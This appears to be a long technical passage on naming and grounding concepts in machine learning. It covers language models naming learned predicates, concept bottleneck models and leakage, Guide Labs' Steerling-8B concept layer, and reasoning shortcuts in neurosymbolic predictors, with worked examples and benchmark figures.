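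To get a less familiar example, Gentili and colleagues designed their own, which the models had probably not seen in training. A learning program had to work out which places can be reached from one another by road. It invented `inv1(A,B)`, which is true if an ordinary or one-way road leads from A to B. Four of the six models tested gave acceptable names, such as `direct_connection` and `is_connected`. But finding routes in a network is another common exercise, and the words `road` and `one_way` were still in the rules. These experiments are therefore good evidence that language models can recognise a familiar concept from its definition, but weak evidence that they can name an unfamiliar one. A more demanding test would replace the remaining names with nonsense words, or use rules from a specialist field and have an expert score the results.

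### Whether names help people

In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by both the accuracy of what a program learns and how well people can understand it. Later definitions of machine learning tended to drop comprehensibility because, unlike accuracy, it was not easy to measure. In *Ultra-strong machine learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) defined comprehensibility so that researchers could measure it in experiments with people. They then tested how well participants understood logic programs with and without invented predicates. The results depended on both a program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous predicates.

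In a second experiment, participants could not learn a relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that a learning program had found.

A person who recognises `inv` as "parent" no longer has to keep two rules in mind, so we would expect them to make fewer mistakes with the grandparent program. But if people who can name a predicate also use it better, the name may not be the cause, since understanding the definition could help them do both. To test whether the name itself helps, an experimenter could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same program, with the predicate labelled `parent` for one group and `inv` for the other.

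### Removing the names from ordinary code

Researchers can easily make this kind of comparison with language models, because they can rename everything in a piece of code without changing what it does. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In one example, GPT-4o correctly summarised a program as a game of Minesweeper. After the researchers removed the names, GPT-4o gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and no longer mentioned a game.

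Without the original names, models' scores for summarizing a collection of such programs fell by 11 to 29 points out of 100. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 87.3 to 58.7. It also graded all the summaries, including its own, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. No model lost more than 6 points on solutions to programming competitions, which mostly use short names such as `n`. If code follows a well-known algorithm, a model can often tell what the code is for without descriptive names.

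The researchers also had the models predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names. With neutral placeholders such as `var1`, accuracy still fell in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.7 to 14.9 points, and rose slightly in the eighth. The two datasets had only 37 and 96 programs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Le and colleagues also renamed variables with long strings that are hard to tell apart. These strings produced the lowest accuracy of all the renaming methods in six of the eight combinations. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with these strings, but only to 85.5% with neutral placeholders such as `var1` and `var2`. Neither kind of label describes anything, but the placeholders are easy to distinguish, so the additional loss is probably due to the models confusing one variable with another.

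Some of the benefit of the original names may come from memorization. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old inputs. On the competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original names, five times with the confusable strings and three times with misleading names. A familiar name can apparently prompt a model to recall an answer from its training data. This can't happen with a function that a learner has just invented, so experiments on published code may overstate how much a name would help with such a function.

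### How a wrong name can do more harm than none

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared missing names with misleading ones. The misleading names came from another, randomly chosen piece of code. They then asked a model to choose between the code's own description and that of the piece that supplied the names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

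| | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, but lost at least 20 points with misleading names. This test is severe because the misleading names match the wrong answer. Misleading names had a milder effect on the models' own summaries, which shifted towards the code the names came from but stayed closer to what the program does. Special prompts and additional training did not remove the models' sensitivity to names.

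Misleading names did less damage in other tests. Le and colleagues also tried names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. When models predicted outputs, these names led to higher accuracy than neutral placeholders in four of eight combinations. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a single variable, such as number or text, when the surrounding code determined it. Changing the variable's name raised or lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

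The difference between the tasks probably explains these results. To predict an output, the models had to work through the program step by step, and a wrong name matters little when they do that. It matters much more when the question is what the code is for and the name seems to answer it. Names mainly serve to save readers from working through definitions, so wrong names are most likely to mislead readers who use names in the normal way.

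None of these experiments shows how strong the effect is in the best models of late 2026. The newest models that Le and colleagues tested are from 2025, and Shen and colleagues tested older ones, although their study appeared in September 2026. The effect was not limited to Codex, but newer models may check names against the code more carefully.

A name that Gentili and colleagues would have accepted could cause trouble for the parcel robot. Suppose its planner has learned a predicate `inv1(A,B)`, which is true if an ordinary door or a one-way security door leads from room A to room B. A language model renames it `directly_connected`. An engineer naturally assumes that the connection runs both ways and adds a rule that the robot can always return the way it came. The robot drives through a security door and can't get back. As with the shadows labelled `obstacle`, the engineer would probably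 have checked what the predicate meant before relying on it if its label had been anonymous.

LILO's published library contains similar mistakes. The function `replace_substring_if_match` adds text after the match instead of replacing it, and one of its listed uses adds an "i" after every vowel. GPT-3.5 also wrote in several descriptions that full stops separate the parts of a word, apparently mistaking the dot in the code, which matches any character in a regular expression, for a literal full stop. These errors come from LILO's best model for REGEX, and its best run solved 93.2% of the test tasks, so a system can perform well despite wrong names. Codex also received examples of how to use the functions, and the systematic search doesn't depend on names.

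The instructions to GPT-3.5 allowed it to leave a function unnamed if it couldn't produce a good name. Grand and colleagues report that it never left one unnamed.

Exact definitions also let an engineer check a name before anyone relies on it, which is harder for the features of a neural network. The engineer could give a second language model only the name and description, have it write the function, and run both versions on the same words. For `replace_substring_if_match`, the two versions would probably return different results on the first word with a match. For a predicate, the engineer can look for a case that fits the name but not the definition, or the reverse. For example, a single one-way door is enough to reject `directly_connected`.

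## Training a layer whose concepts are named in advance

Engineers can list the concepts they want and train one output for each, rather than naming concepts after a system has learned them. If they always train output 1 of the robot's perception network on examples of obstacles, it stands for "obstacle" after every retraining, so the planner's rule about output 1 keeps working. However, the output's exact value may still carry information beyond whether an obstacle is present.

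### Words as classifiers

Some researchers in computational linguistics treat the meaning of a word as a classifier over perceptual input. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (Kennington and Schlangen, 2025) reviews this work. In this approach, the meaning of "red" is a function p_red(x), which takes an object's features x, such as the colours a camera measures, and returns the probability that the word fits. The classifier therefore grounds the word in Harnad's sense.

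The training examples come from people's descriptions of objects. If someone calls an object "the red box", its features become a positive example for "the", "red" and "box". For negative examples, *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics* (2019) randomly samples descriptions that don't contain the word. A red box that someone called "the big box" can therefore become a negative example for "red", so the classifier learns when people use a word, which is not exactly the same as when the word is true of an object.

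To interpret a phrase, the system multiplies the probabilities for its words and picks the object with the highest product. Suppose a red box scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "box", while a red suitcase scores 0.95 and 0.2. The products are 0.72 and 0.19, so the system picks the box. Multiplying works less well when one word changes what another means. If the classifier for "small" has learned from parcels, it will give even the smallest van a low score. Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge that composition is a weakness, because each classifier learns largely independently of the words around it. The classifiers need little data, though. In one experiment, a robot often learned a word from a single use and several camera frames.

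### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses classifiers of this kind to make a further decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the term, although similar methods existed by 2009. One part of the model, g, converts an image x into a value for each named concept, and a second part, f, predicts the final label from these values alone. The prediction is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, the researchers resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit on labels for its concept.

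If y is the correct final label and cⱼ the correct value of concept j, the total error for one image is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y and L_C measure errors in the label and the concepts, and λ sets the importance of the concepts. There are three ways to train the model:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the correct concept values. The two parts work together only after training.
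- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once from the total error, so a wrong label also changes the concept outputs.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard network in the table has no concept outputs, so they trained linear classifiers to read the attributes from its activation vectors.

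| | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The named layer therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In a second test, the networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, and the named layer did not increase the error. The typical error was 0.418 with joint training and 0.441 for the standard network. Radiologists use the ten concepts in that test, such as bone spurs, to assign the grade, so the list left out little that mattered.

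The named layer also helped when the backgrounds of the bird photographs were misleading. The researchers gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test photographs, and the bottleneck models did so in 48.2% to 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

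The original bird attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority value for its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. The output for "black wings" therefore learned something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings" than to "has black wings", and a low value for a white-winged crow would count as an error.

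### Correcting the concepts by hand

A user who notices a wrong concept value can change it, and f then computes a new label. Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by copying the correct values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results also improved substantially, but only after the simulated user had corrected several groups of attributes. These figures are optimistic, since real users make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

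Correcting the concept values helped independently trained models most, because f had learned from correct values. One jointly trained X-ray model with a low λ got slightly worse when the researchers replaced all its concept values with the correct ones. This suggests that the model's values contained information beyond the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

Suppose species A and species B both have red wings, and a network gives "red wing" a value of 0.61 for every A and 0.64 for every B. Both values are above 0.5, so the network classifies the wings correctly every time. But f can compute 100 × (value − 0.625), which is −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and use the sign to identify the species. This is leakage, where a named concept's numerical value carries information beyond the concept itself. Leakage can make a correction harmful. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red and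 sets the value to 1, f computes 37.5 and confidently predicts B, even when the bird is an A.

Joint training encourages leakage, because moving the two values apart reduces the species error and barely affects the concept error. Sequential training doesn't reward g for this. But if A's wings are a slightly duller red, g may give them lower values anyway, and f can learn to use the difference.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and I(c, y) the amount by which knowing c reduces it. If ĉ is the predicted value of a concept and c the correct one, the leakage from the label into the concept is

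max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

If A and B are the only species and are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The correct value is 1 for both, so it provides no information about the species, while the predicted value provides the whole bit. The score is 1, the maximum. A second score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It covers cases where the value for "red wing" also reveals the length of the beak, for example.

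Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. In one test on artificial data, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the labels correctly. They then replaced all the concept values with the correct ones. One model predicted labels as well as f could if trained on correct values, and the other did 30 percentage points worse. In another pair, both models had perfect accuracy before the replacement, and the gap afterwards was 67 points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label leakage score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Increasing λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and very high values made the label predictions worse or increased leakage again.

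The leakage score is an estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.002 for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

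### What rounding cures and costs

If the model rounds every concept value to 0 or 1, both 0.61 and 0.64 become 1, and f can no longer distinguish A from B. Parisini and colleagues combined rounding with independent training and measured leakage close to zero on every dataset. Rounding alone might not be enough, because 112 concepts still allow 2¹¹² patterns of zeros and ones, and joint training could push g to give a wrong value for "long beak" whenever that helps f recognise a species. With independent training, f never learns to use wrong values in this way.

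Rounding also removes information that the name does cover. A value of 0.51 from a blurred photograph and one of 0.99 from a sharp one both become 1, so f can't give less weight to the doubtful value. Koh and colleagues did not test rounding separately, but their independent model, which learned from zeros and ones, had an error rate on bird species 4.1 percentage points higher than the joint model's.

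Even a rounded value for a wing concept may not depend on the bird's wing in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced concept outputs back to the image and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. The risk is greater in systems that learn the named concepts only from rules and final answers, without concept labels.

### When the list is incomplete

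Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the image contains any hint of spread, joint training can encode it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the model's information about spread.

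Designers can add the missing concept, accept lower accuracy, or give f an unnamed side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting concept-based models to the named concepts can substantially reduce their accuracy. A side channel makes the prediction f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the list of named values and ψ(x) is a vector the network can use for anything. But the decision can then bypass the named concepts. If the robot's motor network receives the 512 numbers along with `obstacle`, setting `obstacle` to 0 may not stop it from braking. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections.

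Concept embedding models put the side channel inside the named concepts. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻. If the concept's probability is p, f receives

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

Both vectors depend on the image, so the vector labelled "red wing" can also contain information about the beak, the background or the species. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and Parisini and colleagues found that this extra information was the main reason. Their training includes random corrections, so the models can respond well to a user's corrections despite heavy leakage. A successful correction is therefore weaker evidence of accurate names in these models than in ordinary bottleneck models.

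### Labels made by other models

Long lists of concepts were impractical when people had to label every image. Models trained on images and text, especially CLIP, removed this requirement, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts. CLIP represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space, so a program can score a photograph for "red wing" by comparing the photograph's vector with the phrase's.

These scores may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. CLIP might give a high score for "red wing" to a bird with a red head, and a network trained on its scores would learn the same mistake. Leakage is also harder to measure, because the usual metrics compare predicted values with correct ones, which nobody has collected. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses that even accurate concepts can leak. In its example, a model encodes the name of a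 basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

Guide Labs tested the quality of machine-made labels for text. In February 2026 it released *Steerling-8B*, a language model with a built-in concept layer, and in June it described the model's construction in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A language model first tagged passages from millions of documents. The company merged these tags into about 33,700 named concepts, including some from fixed lists, and trained a smaller model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text.

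A language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average. People rated the names themselves higher. For 34 concepts, they saw the words most typical of the labelled passages and rated how well several names fitted them. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. But in an earlier round with 100 concepts, people found a recognisable concept in the words in only 55% of responses. The ratings measure how well a name fits a list of words, and the list can look right even if many passages are mislabelled.

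### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters and learns by filling in hidden tokens. Its concept layer sits just before the final step, which converts a hidden state h into a score for each possible token. The layer writes h as

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers in training. The residual ε is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. An engineer can therefore list how much each named concept added to the score of a particular word.

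Guide Labs tries to keep the parts separate. For much of training, it sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones, which limits leakage. It also penalises linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts, and randomly switches off the residual so the model learns to rely on it less.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* claims that the layer forces every prediction through concepts that people can interpret, but the layer's design doesn't support this. The residual, ε, is defined as whatever remains of the original h after subtracting the named and unnamed concepts, so the three parts always add up to h, even when the named concepts don't cover all of it. On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to a token's score and the residual for 12.4%, but the 87.6% combines named and unnamed concepts. If the residual contributed 0.6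 to a score of 5, the concepts' share would be 88% whether named concepts contributed 4 and unnamed ones 0.4, or the reverse.

Removing the residual would make the figure 100%, but the designers kept it because removing it in a smaller model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and guessing would give 25% accuracy.

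A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised the concern that training the concept outputs to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Guide Labs tested the concepts' influence by adding a concept's vector to the model's hidden states while it wrote. A language model then scored the texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for quality. After the main training, this method expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction did (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Additional training raised the method's scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The vectors can therefore influence what the model writes, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on the same concepts without the added vectors, since the test changes hidden states in several layers before the concept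 layer.

### The cost in accuracy

On seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Comparable models without a concept layer, most of them from 2023 or 2024, averaged as follows:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Guide Labs points out that these models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. But Steerling-8B has a higher average than Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4%, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Without GSM8K, its average is 52.9%, below Llama 2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% before a final stage of training with more mathematics, so the advantage probably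 comes from the training data.

A fairer comparison trains the same network with and without the layer. Guide Labs did this with smaller models and concluded that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The largest of these runs used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B, and in the smallest models the concept layer made up most of the parameters, which distorts the trend. Steerling-8B did somewhat worse than the trend predicted, with a loss (average prediction error) of 2.72 instead of 2.61. Guide Labs' conclusion is plausible, but confirming it would require an eight-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the layer.

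The unnamed concepts also contain knowledge that nobody put on the list. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. People named these concepts after training, by examining what the model had learned. Unlike the concepts on the list, they may not keep their positions if Guide Labs retrains the model.

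## When a named concept is learned with another meaning

The bird classifiers and Steerling-8B learn their named concepts from labels, which are expensive when people write them and unreliable when machines do. A neurosymbolic predictor, which combines a neural network that predicts concepts with fixed rules that turn them into an answer, can learn from correct answers alone, without concept labels. But it can learn the wrong meanings for its named concepts and still give correct answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these errors, called reasoning shortcuts. In leakage, a concept's value contains information beyond the named concept, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the value may not contain information about the named concept at all.

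Their main example is a car that decides from a dashcam picture whether to stop. The concept extractor is the neural network, which outputs a probability for each named concept, here `pedestrian` and `red_light`. The prior knowledge is the set of rules. Here the only rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. The inference layer applies the rules to the concepts to get the decision. The training data contain pictures and correct decisions, but no labels for the pedestrians or the lights.

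DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, adds neural networks to a probabilistic version of the logic language Prolog. It computes the probability of a decision y for a picture x as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts c for which the rules give y. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.9 for `red_light` and 0.2 for `pedestrian`, and treats the two as independent. The car should go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If "stop" is correct, training pushes this number up. Raising either concept's probability does that, whichever of the two is in the picture.

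### Counting the mappings that fit

We can write each situation as a pair, with the pedestrian first and the red light second, so (1, 0) means a pedestrian and no red light. A mapping specifies which pair the network reports for each true pair. It fits the training data if every decision stays correct:

- (0, 0) is the only pair that means "go", so it has to map to itself.
- (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all mean "stop", so each of them can map to any of the three.

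This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports only a red light in all three cases. More pictures of the same four situations don't help, since all 27 mappings give the right decision every time. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) had already pointed out that a network can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still fit an exhaustive training set.

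If engineers label the concepts in the pictures that show only a pedestrian, the pair (1, 0) has to map to itself, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 mappings. Labelling a second "stop" case leaves three, and labelling the third leaves one.

Engineers could also build the network so that each concept's output depends only on that concept's true value, which means `red_light` can't respond to pedestrians and `pedestrian` can't respond to red lights. Because (0, 0) maps to itself, each output is 0 when its object is absent. In a picture with only a pedestrian, `red_light` is therefore 0, so `pedestrian` has to be 1 or the car would go. The same reasoning applies to a picture with only a red light. Only the intended mapping remains, and the engineers don't need any concept labels to get it.

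These counts assume that each picture shows clearly which concepts are true, that the concepts determine the decision, and that the training decisions are all correct. They also assume that the network fits those decisions perfectly and can learn any mapping our restrictions allow, and that all four situations occur in training. Suppose the training data include red lights without pedestrians, but pedestrians cross only when the car has a red light. Even if each concept depends only on its own true value, `pedestrian` can then stay at 0, because the red light accounts for every stop. The car would not stop for a person who crossed while its light was green.

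The count also leaves out networks that mix mappings, for example by giving the swapped pair half of the probability. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, every mixture that fits consists of mappings that fit individually, so no mixture fits if only the intended mapping is left.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly, because M combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer contribute a factor of M^M. With stop signs as a third reason to stop, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the count rises from 27 to 7⁷, or 823,543. For larger tasks, a program called countrss translates the conditions into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a way to check whether the rules allow any shortcuts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians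 and red lights. These resemble the symmetries of network weights, but they would remain even if training fixed every weight's position. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines the open question of exactly when a set of rules determines what its concepts mean.

### A new rule for emergencies

A shortcut does no damage as long as the system only makes the decisions it was trained on, but it can cause harm when engineers reuse the concepts for other decisions. Suppose they install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that in an emergency, the ambulance may drive through a red light if there is no pedestrian. The driver signals an emergency by switching on the siren, so the network doesn't have to recognise one. While the siren is on, the decision depends only on `pedestrian`. If the network has swapped the two concepts, it outputs a red light and no pedestrian when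 the light is green and someone is crossing, and the ambulance drives on.

Of the 27 mappings, 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. To avoid this, (1, 0) and (1, 1) must each map to a pair that includes a pedestrian. Each has two such options, and (0, 1) can map to any of the three pairs, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 mappings are safe. Eight of these make the ambulance stop unnecessarily at a red light, and the other four always give the right decision. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because training may favour some mappings over others.

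The wrong meaning also misleads people who rely on the names. A technician reading the log finds "red light" listed as the reason the car stopped for a pedestrian. Engineers can formally verify that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but if that output responds to red lights, they have not proved that the car stops for pedestrians.

Renaming the concepts after training helps in some cases. If the network consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights, each output still has a stable meaning, and a few labelled pictures are enough to reveal the swap. If `red_light` responds to both and `pedestrian` to neither, an engineer could accurately rename the first one `reason_to_stop`, but no renaming would let the ambulance distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

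### Two theories of when answers determine concepts

Marconato and colleagues describe two theories. The first concerns identifiability, meaning whether the intended concepts are the only ones that would fit if the network learned perfectly from unlimited data. The count of shortcuts belongs to this theory. It can show how many a remedy removes, but it covers only networks that fit the answers perfectly.

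The second theory comes from statistical learning and concerns how far a low error in the answers limits the error in the concepts. One of its measures is knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that the correct answer rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four pairs and "stop" rules out one. If half the pictures require a stop, the average is 2, and the maximum is 3. Whenever the average is below the maximum, a sufficiently flexible network can have no error in its answers and an unlimited error in its concepts. Many of the individual concepts may still be right, because the error is unlimited in the theorem's logarithmic measure, which goes to infinity as the probability of the true combination approaches zero.

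A more encouraging result applies when the input consists of k similar parts and the same network reads each part separately, as in a system that reads two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. It requires that k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. If the network misreads a digit at a rate ε and the digits in a pair are independent, it makes the same mistake on both at a rate of roughly ε², and then the sum is wrong. The error in the digits is therefore at most proportional to the square root of the error in the sums. If 1% of the sums are wrong, the bound for the digits is about 10% times a constant.

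The condition fails for a rule that depends only on whether two binary digits differ. Both 0, 0 and 1, 1 give "no", so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still always gives the right answer. This rule has 15 shortcuts if the network can learn any mapping, and reading the digits separately removes all of them except this swap. The statistical guarantees also apply to the kind of data used in training, and may not extend to new combinations of concepts. No theory yet covers both imperfect fits and new combinations.

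### Remedies and what they cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts. BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real driving scenes, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and therefore more than two million possible combinations.

Training on several tasks that share concepts can also remove shortcuts. If the car learns the ordinary rule and the emergency rule together, four of the 27 mappings remain. All four identify pedestrians correctly, but some also indicate a red light when only a pedestrian is present. A third task could correct this only if it depended on the light.

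The choice of tasks matters, as Marconato and colleagues show with a network that reads digits separately and learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are 60 ways to assign digits to the four images, because ten ordered pairs add up to 9 and six add up to 5. If the network also has to give the products, 20 and 6, four assignments remain, not one as the review claims, because swapping 4 with 5 or 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. Requiring the network to also output whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out the other three. Adding more sums to the original two would work too, since 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

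Reconstruction requires no labels. Engineers add a second network that learns to rebuild the picture from the concepts and from information about details such as handwriting style. If the first network outputs the same pair for a pedestrian and a red light, the second lacks the information to draw the right one. This rules out mappings that don't keep the four situations distinct, leaving 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 27. The swap is still possible, because the second network can learn to draw a person for `red_light`. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

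Processing objects separately greatly reduces the number of possible mappings. A network that reads two digits together can assign the left digit to the right-hand concept and the right digit to the left-hand concept without changing the sum. Reading each image separately prevents this. In a street scene, however, a person or a program first has to find the objects. Having people draw boxes around them is expensive, and a detection program may introduce errors. Boxes that also mark which object is a pedestrian are concept labels.

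Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The system learns from the sums of digit pairs. The training set covers only some of the possible pairs, and each pair has either two even or two odd digits. The table shows the F1 score for recognising digits, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the network finds most examples of each digit with few false alarms. Besides DeepProbLog, the researchers tested Semantic Loss, which penalises outputs that violate the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. The entropy remedy rewards a network for using all concept values about equally often.

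| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

None of the first three remedies was reliable by itself. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that only all three together match their prototype method on two of the systems, but entropy and labels together were already enough to match it. The three systems have the same shortcuts when each true combination maps to a single learned one, so the large differences between the columns must come from how training searches the possible solutions. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic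 Systems*, likewise found that how a system connects its rules to the network is critical.

### Prototypes

A prototype is the average activation vector of a few labelled examples of a concept. To classify a new image, the network computes its activation vector f(x) and compares it with the prototype z_c of each concept c. The probability of c is proportional to

exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²).

If the squared distances to the prototypes for 3 and 8 are 1 and 3, and the other prototypes are far away, the probability that the image is a 3 is about 88%. The system still learns from sums, but the distances now affect each correction. When the sum is 10 and the first image looks like the labelled 3, training favours 3 + 7 over 8 + 2.

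With one labelled image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.04 to 0.96. On Kand-Logic, a benchmark where the system must recognise patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.94. But part of the gain comes from the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained ordinary networks on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies before the main training, DeepProbLog reached 0.55 on digits and 0.91 on shapes. Prototypes therefore helped a lot on digits but very little on shapes. The method also depends on an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, the score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

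The researchers proved that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that all images of a concept end up closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one. A single label can then correct the whole group. Handwritten 3s probably meet this condition after some training, but pedestrians may not, because they vary in size, clothing and position, and other objects may hide part of them.

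On BDD-OIA, the researchers labelled 126 pictures with all 21 concepts, or 2,646 labels in total. DeepProbLog's F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, so even this small improvement is uncertain. But a measure of how far the network merges different concepts into one fell from 0.82 to 0.35. Marconato and colleagues report that four of the ten remedies they review, including concept labels and prototypes, have been tested on this benchmark, and none eliminated shortcuts.

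*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) presented a version, Soft-PNet, that doesn't need a new training objective for every set of rules. Soft-PNet first stores valid solutions. For a sum of 10, these are the nine pairs from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. It then scores a selection of them by how well the digits match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the pairs with the highest scores.

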